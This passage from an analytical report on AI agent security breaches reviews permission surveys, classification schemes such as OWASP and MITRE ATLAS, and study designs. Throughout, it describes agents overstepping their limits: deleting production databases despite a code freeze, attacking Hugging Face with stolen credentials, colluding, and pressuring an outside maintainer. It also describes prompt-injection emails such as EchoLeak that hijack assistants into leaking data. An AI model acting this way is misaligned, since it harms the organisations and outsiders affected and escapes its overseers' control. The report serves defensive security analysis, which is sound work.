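"Broad" here means more access than a person would get for the same work. When interviewers asked about this, 51% of respondents said AI systems had slightly more access and 19% said significantly more. Copilot's access would count as narrow by this standard, because it can read no more than its user can.

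The group with narrow access probably contained only about 60 organisations, around 10 of which reported an incident. Even so, chance is very unlikely to explain a 59-point gap. The gap for static credentials is less certain. If the respondents were a random sample, its margin of error would be about 14 points.

Teleport's marketing overstates its survey results. A press release from Teleport (2026) says that companies with excessive permissions experience "4.5x more security incidents", but the survey counted organisations with at least one incident, so a company with ten incidents counted the same as a company with one. Another Teleport article says that applying least privilege "decreases incident rates by 4.5x", but the survey did not test the effect of changing an agent's permissions.

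### Why the comparison does not show cause

How heavily a company uses AI may affect both the permissions it grants and the incidents it reports, which would confound the link between them. A company that runs hundreds of agents has more chances of an incident than one that runs three, and it may also give them broader access because they do more kinds of work. Heavy use, rather than confidence itself, could also explain why confident companies reported more incidents, since companies that use AI heavily may feel more confident about it. Teleport similarly suggests that the rate is high in financial services because the industry is further ahead in adopting AI.

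Better-run companies may also detect, define and report incidents differently. Suppose agents at two companies each try to open a salary file. At one company, permissions block the attempt and staff record an incident. At the other, the agent opens the file and nobody notices. The company with tighter permissions then reports more incidents, so a survey would understate the benefit of least privilege.

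Other biases would exaggerate it. The same person described both the access and the incidents, and people who think well of their company may give favourable answers to both questions. An investigation after an incident may also reveal that an agent had too much access, while a company with no incident never checks. Attribution is uncertain too. In a February survey of 300 business leaders by the fraud-prevention company Arkose Labs, only 26% were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident, according to Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*

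Teleport's own numbers allow a rough test of some of these explanations. If permissions had no effect and only the factor behind companies' confidence mattered, the gap in incident rates would be at most 39 points, not 59. That maximum assumes that every company with broad access was confident and no company with narrow access was. By the same reasoning, differences between industries could produce a gap of at most 48 points. Neither factor alone can explain the whole gap, but several together could, especially if hindsight also affected the answers.

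The static-credential result is easier to explain by other factors. Confidence alone could account for the full 20-point difference if the share of confident companies were about 51 points higher among heavy users of static credentials than among light users. That imbalance would be large but possible. To isolate the effect of permissions, researchers would have to change them at comparable companies and count incidents the same way at each.

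### Permissions measured directly

Software can read many permission settings directly, without a survey. Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) found that in 18% of organisations, Amazon's cloud AI services could take on roles with seriously excessive permissions. Tenable, a security company, analysed anonymised data from cloud and business systems from April to October 2025, and to December for AI.

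Information Security Buzz quotes a Tenable employee who says that 52% of organisations had non-human identities with critically excessive permissions. Non-human identities include ordinary programs as well as agents. Of all identities with critical permissions, 49% had been unused for at least 90 days. A few of these unused identities may exist for a yearly job, but most companies could probably disable many of them without disrupting work.

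Tenable's 18% is much lower than Teleport's 70%, partly because Tenable counted only severely excessive access in one cloud provider's AI services, while Teleport also counted companies that gave AI only slightly more access than a person. An AI service may also be able to take on a role that no agent has ever used, so the 18% does not measure agents' actual access.

Parkinson and colleagues cite a study that found too many permissions in nearly all the GitHub workflows examined. This is stronger evidence that companies grant more access than their software needs. However, the study covered ordinary automation rather than AI agents, and measurements of permissions do not show whether companies with tighter settings had fewer breaches.

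### Which findings survive the sponsors' interests

Aembit, Strata, Okta, Token Security and Teleport all sell identity products, so a finding is more credible when it does not depend on one sponsor's wording. One such finding is that many agents lack their own identities, although how many is uncertain. EMA found that 54.5% of organisations required unique identities for all agents and enforced the rule, while only 36% in Aembit's survey used dedicated identities at all. Even in EMA's survey, more than four in ten organisations did not consistently enforce such a rule.

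Admissions of ignorance are also fairly credible, because security staff have little reason to invent them. In Aembit's survey, 33% did not know how often their organisation changed agents' credentials, and another 9% said it rarely or never did. These answers suggest that a stolen credential might work for a long time, though they do not show that the credentials gave agents too much access.

Only 27% of respondents to Illumio's survey said that advanced AI had made dividing up networks more important, even though Illumio sells software for this. When asked to choose their two main controls for AI, only 25% picked an explicit definition of what an agent may do. Some of the others may have had such a definition but considered it less important than their two choices. But 69% of the same respondents said that limiting what AI can access matters more than trying to predict every threat, which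 means many of them were not prioritizing a control they believed in.

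## Whether agent breaches need new security categories

Security staff had categories for stolen credentials, excessive permissions and failed isolation long before companies used agents. Specialists disagree about whether those categories are enough. Some see agent breaches as old failures happening faster. Others argue that agents break the assumptions behind existing identity systems. Still others want to keep the old controls and add a category for agents that use permitted access in ways nobody intended.

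How a company categorises a breach affects how it responds. If an agent deletes a database, a company that records a permissions error will probably narrow the agent's permissions, while one that records agent misbehaviour may switch to another model and leave the permissions unchanged. A new category is therefore worth having if it changes which control the company chooses, which team responds, what staff monitor, or the company's duty to notify anyone outside it.

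### Old failures at greater speed

In their August 2026 post for NIST, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo describe many of the challenges as "the same issues that have plagued identity management systems for decades". They discuss five bad practices: sharing credentials with agents, using long-lived keys, granting broad access, running agents under a user's account, and relying too heavily on human approval. Companies made all of these mistakes before they had agents. The mistakes do more damage with agents because agents work faster and may try several routes to a goal.

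This view has a practical advantage, because a company that thinks it faces an entirely new threat may wait for new products when it could start issuing short-lived, narrow tokens today. Many of the incidents also support it. PocketOS's domain token and Hugging Face's connector account both had far more access than their tasks required, which is the problem least privilege was meant to correct.

Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. Cosgrove is chief marketing officer at the security company Mimecast, according to its *Shadow AI Agent Attacks and What You Can Do Today*. Mimecast makes a similar case at length in *Securing the agentic enterprise*. People create agents and share their own credentials with them, so an agent's risk profile is "a direct function of the humans behind them".

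Mimecast's best example is an agent that an employee set up for research. It copied the company's entire OneDrive file storage to an outside account and kept running for months after the employee left. Staff noticed only when its unusually heavy traffic set off an alert. Mimecast doesn't name the company, so outsiders can't check the story. If it is accurate, the ordinary practice of disabling a departing employee's credentials would have stopped the agent much sooner, though not before it made the first copies.

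Inheritance explains an agent's access better than it explains the agent's actions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had inherited no access to its systems, and no employee's habits explain why they targeted it. Mimecast describes prompt injection as the most novel threat it covers. A careful employee's agent can read the same malicious email as a careless employee's, so the risk depends only partly on the person behind the agent.

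Fisher and Galluzzo of NIST also concede that agents create "novel" identity challenges. They consider consumer services harder to secure than a company's own systems, because the company has little control over the agent's identity and may struggle to tell it from a human. A reader commenting on their post objects that permissions limit what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access. This is true, but it was already true of employees and ordinary programs.

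Some writers take a middle position. Hengesbaugh's *Thought for the week* quotes a Forbes article that calls agents "a familiar problem in an unfamiliar form". In *Emerging Enterprise Security Risks of AI*, Recorded Future expects agents to speed up existing security problems but treats malicious prompts as a risk unique to AI.

### Assumptions that agents break

In ISACA's *The Looming Authorization Crisis* (2025), the identity specialist Vatsal Gupta argues that OAuth and similar standards assume predictable software and a single authenticated party. An agent might work for several people at once, create a sub-agent and disappear within seconds.

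Gupta lists seven problems. Four are mostly larger versions of problems companies already had with ordinary software: permissions are too coarse, companies must issue and revoke too many tokens, programs accumulate too many accounts, and cutting off access in one service may leave it working in another.

There is a stronger case that agents break the other three assumptions. Existing standards cannot easily represent long chains of delegation. They often fix access at the start of a session and don't revise it when circumstances change. They also rely on an established authority to vouch for each party, which agents from different organisations may not have. The assumption about sessions is probably the most important. An employee usually does much the same job throughout a session, but an agent may read a stranger's email partway through and change its plan.

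Gupta describes a remedy that would record every delegation as a link in a graph. A company could then cut the link between an invoice agent and its payment sub-agent without stopping the invoice agent from reading bills. The design builds on OAuth extensions and AuthZEN, and Gupta thinks companies can extend least privilege and the separation of duties to agents. Gupta and NIST therefore disagree less than the article's title suggests. Both want narrow, short-lived authority based on existing standards, but Gupta thinks more is missing than NIST does.

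Gupta (2026), in *Continuous Authorization for Autonomous Agent Ecosystem*, again argues that agents do not fit systems designed around human roles and separate sessions. The Cloud Security Alliance takes a more moderate view. It considers roles the right baseline for what an identity may generally do, but treats deciding whether to allow a particular action at a particular moment as a different problem.

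Better records of delegation would do little against some kinds of hijacking. In the EchoLeak demonstrations, Copilot was acting for its user and was authorized to access the data, so even a perfect delegation graph would have shown both to be true.

### Permitted actions that nobody intended

*AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) divides agent breaches into two kinds. In a containment failure, an agent defeats security controls to gain more access, as OpenAI's agents did. In an authority failure, an agent uses access it already has to go far beyond its task. Bhushan, who designs identity systems for companies, cites the UK AI Security Institute's July tests as an example of an authority failure because agents acted against outsiders without breaking out of the sandbox.

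Bhushan uses "containment" to mean sandboxes and other barriers, while Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) uses it to mean least privilege. An authority failure can also cause damage well outside the access an agent needs, so it may not be a contained breach in the sense used here.

Bhushan is right that a breach can occur without any check failing. Bhushan wants companies to check whether an agent may call a service and also be able to prove who authorised the action and which delegation covers it now. To make this possible, logs would record the person, the agent and the running program separately, and each permission check would consider the task as well as the requested action.

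The institute's tests are a weak example, however, because the agents relied mostly on excess access, which least privilege already covers. A better example is the invoice agent that splits a bill to avoid an approval limit. It needs permission to make payments below the limit, so a narrower role would not help.

Some incidents also do not fit neatly into either of Bhushan's two kinds. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database found the token in a file it could read, so it did not break through a barrier. But nobody had given it that token, so it was not simply misusing its own authority. This case is easier to classify by whether the access was needed, excess or unauthorised.

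### What OpenAI's report supports

Both sides can cite OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion. It concludes that groups of attacking agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", and that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication remain as important as ever. It also warns against trusting any single control, and recommends protecting each system with several independent ones so that an agent has to defeat them all.

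In its section on incident response, OpenAI writes that agents can behave in ways that "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". Recognising such behaviour may require specialists in alignment (making models act as their developers intend) and model training, as well as security staff.

These statements are compatible because they are about different things. The agents used stolen credentials and software flaws, which defenders know how to guard against. But OpenAI found the behaviour of its own models hard to classify, and that affected who should have responded. The staff who handled the 27 June alert identified the network activity correctly but advised that the test could continue.

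OpenAI's new plan defines behaviour that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. It specifies which teams take part and who may decide to stop or restart an activity or notify affected outsiders. An existing security plan could have included all of this, so the incident does not prove that OpenAI needed a new category. But a named category makes it less likely that each team will assume another team is responsible for the problem.

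OpenAI also thinks companies should stop assuming that a sophisticated intrusion needs people directing it continuously. That affects how quickly defenders must respond, even if every technique the agents use is familiar.

### Insiders and confused deputies

Many security specialists compare agents to insiders, meaning employees or contractors who misuse legitimate access. Brookings' *Addressing 'insider' AI agents with Camille Stewart Gloster* features Stewart Gloster, who wrote *The Insider You Built*. In *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, Schuett (2026) applies the comparison to the Hugging Face intrusion and points out that agents can improvise while using legitimate credentials.

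Comparing agents to employees helps companies choose controls. Companies already limit what one employee can do alone, review people's access and remove it when they leave. These controls don't depend on proving bad intent, which an agent may not have. Most agents are better compared to careless employees than to malicious ones. ISACA's *The Unwitting Accomplice Behind the Modern Insider Threat* notes that AI systems need no motive to cause catastrophic outcomes, and that negligent insiders are still a bigger risk than malicious ones.

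But companies also manage insiders by vetting them, watching for grievances and threatening dismissal, none of which transfers well to software. Schuett's example has another problem, because the agents were insiders only at OpenAI. Hugging Face faced ordinary intruders, so monitoring its own staff would have been the wrong defence.

The comparison with insiders is also imperfect for agents that a company buys. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Agents as Both Third-Party Risk and Insider Threat* describes them as coming from an outside supplier but having an insider's privileges. Drift's customers had to trust Salesloft's security as well as the chat agent's behaviour. Managing a supplier usually involves contracts and the right to be told about breaches, which an insider programme might overlook.

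Attacks on AI agents do not succeed every time. In the AgentDojo tests, 39.9% of attacks succeeded against an undefended GPT-4o agent, and when Anthropic replayed its incidents, the same model sometimes continued and sometimes stopped. Okta therefore overstates how different agents are when it argues that they combine the broad access of people with the reliable exploitability of software, so that an attack that works once will always work. Its point that attackers can automate their attempts is more convincing, because an attack that works four times in ten is still dangerous if trying again takes almost no effort.

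A hijacked agent is more like a confused deputy, which is tricked into using its authority for someone else, than like an insider. Treating it as a confused deputy leads investigators to ask where an instruction came from, a question they might reach in an insider investigation only after asking what the agent was trying to do.

The confused deputy concept does not help with overreach, because no outsider is misdirecting the agent. Nobody tricked the agent that deleted PocketOS's data, for example. Capabilities, the traditional remedy for confused deputies, also fit agents poorly, because an agent decides which file a request refers to, and malicious text can influence that decision.

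### The OWASP list

OWASP announced a list of ten risks for AI agents in December 2025. In the announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) claim that the nature of security "changed forever" once AI began taking actions. But most of the risks on the list have a close older equivalent.

| OWASP entry | What it covers | Closest older category |
|---|---|---|
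| Agent goal hijack | Hidden instructions redirect an agent | Injection attack or confused deputy, in part |
| Tool misuse | An agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Misuse of authorised access |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Credentials let an agent act beyond its scope | Stolen credentials or excess privilege |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Someone tampers with components an agent loads while running | Software supply-chain attack |
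| Unexpected code execution | An agent runs a command that gives an attacker control | Remote code execution |
| Memory and context poisoning | Planted information changes an agent's later behaviour | Data tampering, in part |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone fakes or intercepts messages between agents | Spoofing and interception |
| Cascading failures | One fault spreads through connected agents | Cascading failure in linked systems |
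| Human-agent trust exploitation | A persuasive explanation wins approval for a harmful action | Social engineering |
| Rogue agents | An agent departs from its intended scope | Malicious insider, but no close equivalent for software |

Goal hijack and memory poisoning are partly new because language models cannot reliably separate instructions from data. A false note in an agent's memory can therefore change what the agent tries to do, as well as give it a wrong fact, weeks after the attacker has gone.

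Rogue agents are the clearest addition, because ordinary programs have bugs but do not devise a new plan when the first one fails. However, this entry also has the least settled meaning. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. Auth0, which sells login software, defines rogue agents as "compromised" agents that deviate from their scope, and Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* refers to "compromised or malicious" ones. Read strictly, the two vendors' definitions would exclude an agent that overreached without being hijacked or meaning any harm.

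The OWASP announcement's example of a rogue agent is Replit's agent, which deleted Jason Lemkin's database. The agent ignored a code freeze, but it used access the platform had given it, so the case fits tool misuse about as well. The announcement also lists an attack on GitHub's MCP tools under supply chain. If this is the attack that Parkinson and colleagues discuss, in which a malicious instruction led an agent to publish private code, it was a goal hijack made worse by a token with broad access. Two people using this list to count incidents could easily get different totals for each category.

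Overlapping entries matter less in a checklist than in a set of statistics, because a developer who works through all ten will consider the important controls, whichever entry covers them. An earlier OWASP list, for language-model applications in general, had a single entry called "excessive agency". The new list splits that problem into parts that a developer can address separately.

The announcement says the risks are not theoretical, but it names an incident for only six of the ten. It gives none for messages between agents, and the Hugging Face intrusion has since exposed a gap in that category. OWASP's entry covers protecting agents' messages from tampering, but OpenAI's agents were not supposed to exchange messages at all. Encrypting and signing those messages would, if anything, have made the problem worse. Collusion fits better under rogue agents, where Palo Alto Networks includes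 it.

### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains two catalogues of attackers' methods. ATT&CK covers attacks on computer systems in general, and ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems. Both divide attacks into tactics, which are the attacker's immediate aims, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) say in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that traditional security models "remain essential" but do not fully capture the attack paths that AI introduces. The project they describe added or updated more than 45 techniques and more than 20 case studies.

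A security team can use such a catalogue to find the steps that many attacks share. Sundar (2026) reports in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* that MITRE did this for incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent. MITRE found new ways to run an exploit and identified "chokepoint" techniques that attackers depend on. These findings are more useful than a general warning about agents because blocking a common step can stop several different attacks.

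Overreach is harder to place in ATLAS. MITRE describes ATLAS tactics as things "the adversary is trying to" do, and it links the initial access tactic to its counterpart in ATT&CK. This works for a hijacked agent because there is an attacker. When Replit's agent deleted a database, there was no adversary unless the agent counts as one, and calling it one would be misleading because the customer had been directing it for days and wanted it to keep working.

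Whether the Hugging Face intrusion needs new security categories depends on whether the analyst takes Hugging Face's or OpenAI's point of view. Hugging Face could describe everything the agents did to it as an adversary's tactics. OpenAI also needed to explain why its own test produced an adversary, which a catalogue of attack methods does not cover.

MITRE has also expanded its older catalogue, ATT&CK, whose October release added techniques that target or use AI (*Updates*, 2026). *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) had already used ATT&CK to classify real attacks by people who used AI. The existing techniques described the attacks adequately, but the paper concludes that counting an attacker's techniques, or judging their sophistication, may no longer show how dangerous the attacker is. Its cases concern AI as an attacker's tool, so they offer little guidance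 on how to classify a breach in which a company's own agent exceeds its authority.

### An overreach case: the AI Security Institute's tests

A new category would have made little difference to the choice of control in the institute's July tests. Calling the problem excess access is enough to identify the right remedy, which is to let agents download tools but not post to outside sites. Bhushan's proof of delegation would have added little, because GitHub had no way to ask whether the institute had authorised a particular account or message.

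A category for permitted but unintended actions could have made a larger difference to what staff watched for. The monitoring system raised an alarm when data left through Tor, three days after the unsanctioned activity began. Registering an account or proposing a code change on GitHub looks normal on a network, so staff would have had to compare these actions with the agent's task to see that it should not have been doing either. The new category would give them a reason to make that comparison while the agent is running. They would also get false alarms, because a useful agent often takes steps that nobody listed in advance.

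The label would also affect who responds. Network specialists can cut off a connection, but someone who knows the test has to judge whether the agent misunderstood its instructions or ignored them. At the institute, a faulty prompt had contributed to some of the behaviour, and an investigation limited to the network would have left that prompt in place.

A separate category for overreach may be most needed in incident reporting. Many existing reporting duties depend on an incident's effect. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, defines a breach by what happens to personal data, including accidental loss, whatever the cause. An agent that invents people to pressure a software maintainer may not trigger such a rule if no personal data is lost or exposed. The maintainer would still want to know that the messages came from a government test. The institute published its account,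 but a company with a reputation to protect might not. OpenAI's new plan covers notifying affected outsiders "where appropriate", which lets the company decide when to notify them.

### A hijacking case: EchoLeak

How staff classify a breach like EchoLeak greatly affects which controls they choose. If a customer had noticed private files leaving through Copilot and treated this as a compromised account, staff would probably have reset the user's password and ended their sessions. Neither step would have removed the malicious email or the flaw that let it work. Treating the leak as a hijacking would have led them to look for the source of the instruction and restrict where Copilot's answers could send data.

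The warning signs also differ, because monitoring for unfamiliar network addresses would not have flagged Copilot. An agent that reads outside content and then sends out private data is suspicious, though either action alone could be harmless. Sometimes suspicious content can be detected before the agent acts. Mimecast reports that a detection system flagged an email with hidden text instructing AI systems to send financial data to an outside address, but EchoLeak showed that a filter can miss such an email.

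Responsibility would also shift away from the staff who manage accounts, because they would have had no stolen credential to revoke. The email team could have found and deleted the message, but only Microsoft could repair Copilot. A customer that called the problem an insider incident might have spent its time questioning the employee whose files leaked.

The duty to report breaches would barely change. EchoLeak has no known victims, and Aim Labs and Microsoft handled it like any other software flaw. If an attacker had used it to take personal data, the affected companies would have had to consider the same legal duties as after any other leak.

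Adding two questions to an ordinary incident form could provide much of the benefit in both cases. The first is whether the access was needed, excess or unauthorised, and the second is who, if anyone, was steering the agent. Staff would record Replit's deletion as excess access with nobody steering the agent towards it, and EchoLeak, if someone had used it, as mostly excess access with an outsider in control. They could answer both questions without deciding whether the agent was "rogue", and could still use the older categories for everything else.

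## Which studies would decide the question

Both sides of the dispute over agent breaches can cite the incidents so far, because most of the companies involved had broken rules that both sides accept. PocketOS left a token with far too much access in a file, and OpenAI let many test runs share a credential. The two sides disagree about whether conventional controls contain a breach when a company follows those rules.

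If existing controls are enough, a well-configured organisation should see little damage outside the access its agents need. If they aren't, its agents should still cause serious damage through valid, narrowly scoped permissions. For example, its invoice agent would keep paying inflated bills from approved suppliers, and its support agent would keep leaking the customer records it has to read.

Both predictions could come true at once. A company might find that its agents did a great deal of damage, all of it through access they needed. A study therefore has to measure the damage done through needed and unneeded access separately, which a count of incidents would not do.

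| Where well-configured organisations see damage | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Hardly anywhere | Existing controls suffice |
| Needed access | Permissions work, but companies also need other safeguards, such as checks on each payment |
| Unauthorised access | Companies need better isolation, patching or protection of credentials |
| Excess access | The organisations were not well configured after all, or least privilege is too hard to apply |

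### Deciding in advance what an agent needs

Before any incident happens, researchers would have to decide which organisations are well configured. Otherwise, supporters of existing controls could explain away every bad result by saying the permissions must have been too broad.

This is difficult even for ordinary accounts. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* questions what counts as an "excessive permission" and calls informed least-privilege decisions in the cloud "an almost impossible task" under normal time pressure.

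The access an agent needs also depends on the plan it chooses, so Zhou and Zhang suggest setting a minimum quality for the result and comparing all the plans that meet it. Researchers could then define needed access as what the least intrusive plan requires. If no plan is clearly the least intrusive, they should report results for each candidate.

Studies should also examine the permissions an agent actually receives, not just the company's written policy. In one of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the policy correctly records both limits. The system then issues a general credential for sending mail. An auditor who read only the policy would wrongly classify this agent as narrowly scoped.

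### Incident reports that record access

The easiest study would collect better incident reports that list the access the company granted, the access the task needed and the access the agent used. Surapani and colleagues also ask whose authority the agent was using, for what task, and through which chain of delegation.

Ordinary logs may not contain the answers. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) examines nine reported incidents to see what evidence an insurer would have needed. In one, the open-source agent OpenClaw deleted a Meta safety director's emails. The director thought the agent had lost the instruction to wait for approval when it summarised its conversation history. If the agent used a dedicated email tool and the system recorded the user's consent, a log could identify every unapproved deletion. If it used a general command line, the log might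 show only an unapproved command, not which emails it deleted.

Engineers are working on better records of agents' activity. The IETF's draft standard *Verifiable ACRs* (2026) is meant to preserve these records in a form that can later serve as evidence. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework, a common format for security logs, added fields for AI operations and privilege analysis in March, according to *Future Proofing the Foundation for AI Ready Security Operations*.

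Even perfect breach reports could not show how often agents with narrow permissions avoid breaches. If 70 of 100 reports described damage done through access the agent didn't need, removing that access would not necessarily have prevented all 70 breaches, because some attackers would have used the access it needed instead.

### Similar teams before and after a change

A company could narrow the permissions of one team's agents and leave a similar team's unchanged. Suppose both teams start with 8 incidents per 1,000 tasks. A year later, the second team's rate has fallen to 6, perhaps because the models improved, and the first team's has fallen to 4. The first team's rate would probably have fallen by 2 anyway, so the best estimate is that narrower permissions prevented the other 2 incidents per 1,000 tasks.

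This works only if the two teams would otherwise have changed in the same way. A company is most likely to narrow permissions after a bad year, and a bad year tends to be followed by a better one anyway. It may improve its logging at the same time, which would make the narrower permissions look less effective than they are. Keeping the logging constant would help, as would narrowing several teams' permissions on different dates chosen in advance.

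### Assigning permissions at random

Random assignment can deal with most of these problems. A company could randomly give each new internal agent either its usual permissions or a narrower set. This would not require making any agent less safe than it is now. Verizon describes its own work as exploratory and writes that "proving causality is best left to randomized control trials."

The trial would need quite a lot of agents. Suppose that 10% of agents with the usual permissions cause an incident each year and that narrower permissions cut this to 5%. Both rates are invented. The number of agents needed in each group is:

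n = 7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) / 0.05² ≈ 430

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power, both common choices. A 5% significance level means that if permissions made no difference, the trial would still find a difference 5% of the time. A power of 80% means that if the rates really are 10% and 5%, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The part of the formula in brackets measures how much chance variation to expect in the two groups, and 0.05 is the difference between the rates.

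A year-long trial would therefore need about 860 agents in total. It should produce about 43 incidents in one group and 22 in the other. Rarer incidents require far more agents. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the same formula gives about 4,700 agents per group.

Like many of the laboratory tests, the trial should also record how much work the agents completed and how often they interrupted someone for approval.

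### Why 430 agents may not be enough

The formula assumes that each agent's result is independent of the others. Agents in one company often share a model, a login system and tool servers, so a single malicious document might hijack 20 of them on the same morning. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face intrusion, but researchers should count it as one event rather than 700.

If researchers assign whole companies to one setting or the other, they can account for the correlation between agents in the same company by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of agents per company and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 50 agents per company and a correlation of only 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45. Each group then needs almost 1,500 agents, from about 30 companies.

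Randomising agents within one company would take fewer agents, but the result might not apply elsewhere. The groups could also affect each other. If an agent with narrow permissions passes a malicious instruction to one with broad permissions, the damage will appear in the wrong group.

Dependence between records also makes estimates from existing data less certain. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 public reports of agent-related events. In 336 of them, a generative AI system took the action, and 24% of those involved real harm. The uncertainty range for that percentage was 20–29% when each record was treated as independent, but 15–38% after allowing for records that came from the same website.

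### Losses too rare for a trial

A trial of this size would provide almost no information about the risk of a loss like Binance's. If one agent in 10,000 caused a catastrophe each year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a trial with 860 agents would be about 8%. If none of the 430 agents with narrow permissions caused a catastrophe, their true rate could still be as high as 0.7% a year, which would mean 70 catastrophes a year at a company with 10,000 agents.

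If a catastrophe did happen during the trial, it would dominate the comparison of losses. The group that had it would look far worse, even if the permissions had nothing to do with it.

Researchers can work out what permissions would allow an intruder to do without waiting for a breach. Verizon reports results from attack graphs, which map how an intruder could move from one account to another. In 16% of organisations, an intruder who started with low-level access had at least an 80% chance of taking over a key administrative account or system. Repeating this analysis before and after narrowing agents' permissions would show whether the worst routes had closed.

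Reports of near misses could help too. Kumar and colleagues point to NASA's voluntary reporting system for aviation, which merges several reports of the same event into one record. NASA warns that its reports cannot show how often problems occur, but they can reveal a dangerous pattern before it causes a crash.

### Varying permissions and isolation separately

Most published experiments have varied an agent's permissions without separately varying what its software can reach. A better test would run the same tasks and attacks with broad and narrow permissions, each with and without isolation.

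All four are necessary because the two controls may stop the same attacks. If narrow permissions alone stop 50 of 100 attacks and isolation alone stops 60, the two together might stop as few as 60 or as many as 100. A company deciding whether to pay for both needs to know how many more attacks the combination would stop.

The tests should include agents that overreach without an attacker. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent and found that all 1,054 of InjecAgent's test cases involved an attacker. The registry contains 92 failures with no attacker, 87 of which caused real harm. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) rebuilds real incidents as tests, which is one way to fill this gap. Researchers could repeat the Replit deletion with the live database set to read-only, then with the agent unable to connect to it.

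Researchers should run some tests in which every agent has exactly the permissions it needs, to see what still goes wrong. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user authorises the purchase of one item. The user's agent passes the job to two others, each with permission to buy one item. Both buy one, so the user ends up with two items even though each agent stayed within its limit. Critics of existing controls predict failures like this.

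Zhou and Zhang also want tests to count blocked requests, completed violations and wrongly refused legitimate actions separately. A single total could make a strict system that blocked 50 forbidden requests look worse than a lax one that let 10 through. But none of these tests can measure how often agents in real companies face such situations.

### The data available in late 2026

No public source covers all three kinds of access. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers and researchers use to track harm from all kinds of AI, added 148 entries between May and July. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) groups 11 of them under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. At least three of the 11 are about criminals using AI, so at most eight are breaches by companies' own agents.

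Atherton warns against reading the groups as measures of frequency. For example, the database has a cluster of entries from Kosovo because Atherton searched for them. The number of new entries rose to 148 from 108 in an earlier roundup, which covered November to January, but this increase does not show that harm became more common.

The OECD runs a monitor that gathers news reports and labels them by industry, type of harm and people affected. Its summaries can be misleading about access and damage. The AI-generated summary *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes the loss of "all backups", although Railway had disaster backups elsewhere and recovered the data. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to relabel entries from the AI Incident Database, so the project adds no new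 incidents.

| Source | Agent incidents | Granted access | Needed access | Used access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 11 of 148 recent entries, including some attacks by criminals | No required field | No required field | Sometimes in the description |
| OECD monitor | Some, including PocketOS | No required field | No required field | Sometimes in the description |
| Registry by Kumar and colleagues | 336 in which a generative system acted | A field, but too few sources give the information | No separate field | Partly, through the type of attack and its target |
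| Verizon | No separate category | No separate field | No separate field | Partly, through the action and what it affected |

The registry comes closest to what researchers need, but Kumar and colleagues left tool privilege and the performance of controls out of their analysis because the sources contained too little information about them. Fully autonomous systems caused real harm in 54% of their records, compared with 8% for systems that needed approval, but this difference is not strong evidence for human approval. The approval group contains only one attack or attempted attack in the wild and one failure without an attacker. The rest are mostly flaws that researchers reported or demonstrated, which rarely involve real harm.

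METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* adds 21 cases from Anthropic's documents, three from OpenAI's and two that companies shared anonymously. METR says that the public information is often very limited and that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

Verizon has by far the largest sample, with more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. It classifies whoever caused a breach as external, internal or a business partner, and has no category for agents. Its main findings on AI concern attackers who use it, employees who use it without permission, and bots that visit websites. It covers the Drift theft as a breach through a supplier. Its material on companies' own agents is mostly advice to watch machine accounts, which it expects agents to use.

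Verizon also counts an incident as a breach only if an unauthorised party obtained data, so some of the best-known agent incidents, such as the deletions at Replit and PocketOS, would count as incidents but not breaches. VERIS, the recording format behind Verizon's report, does not yet capture the order of events, which investigators need to tell whether an agent stole a credential first or already had the access.

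Mandatory reporting could reveal breaches that companies would rather not disclose, but EU and US rules mostly require information about consequences. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, organisations must report the kind of breach, roughly how many people it affected, its likely consequences and their response. The EU's NIS2 directive, which covers services such as energy and health care, also requires organisations to report the likely root cause. A rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 required listed companies to disclose the nature, scope, timing and likely effect of any cyber incident that mattered to investors.

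None of these rules requires a company to report what access an agent was granted, needed and used, or to say that an agent caused the incident, so the notices cannot give a reliable count. A root-cause report might mention an overly broad token if the company thought it relevant. When narrow permissions stop a hijacked agent before it does any damage, the company usually doesn't have to report anything.
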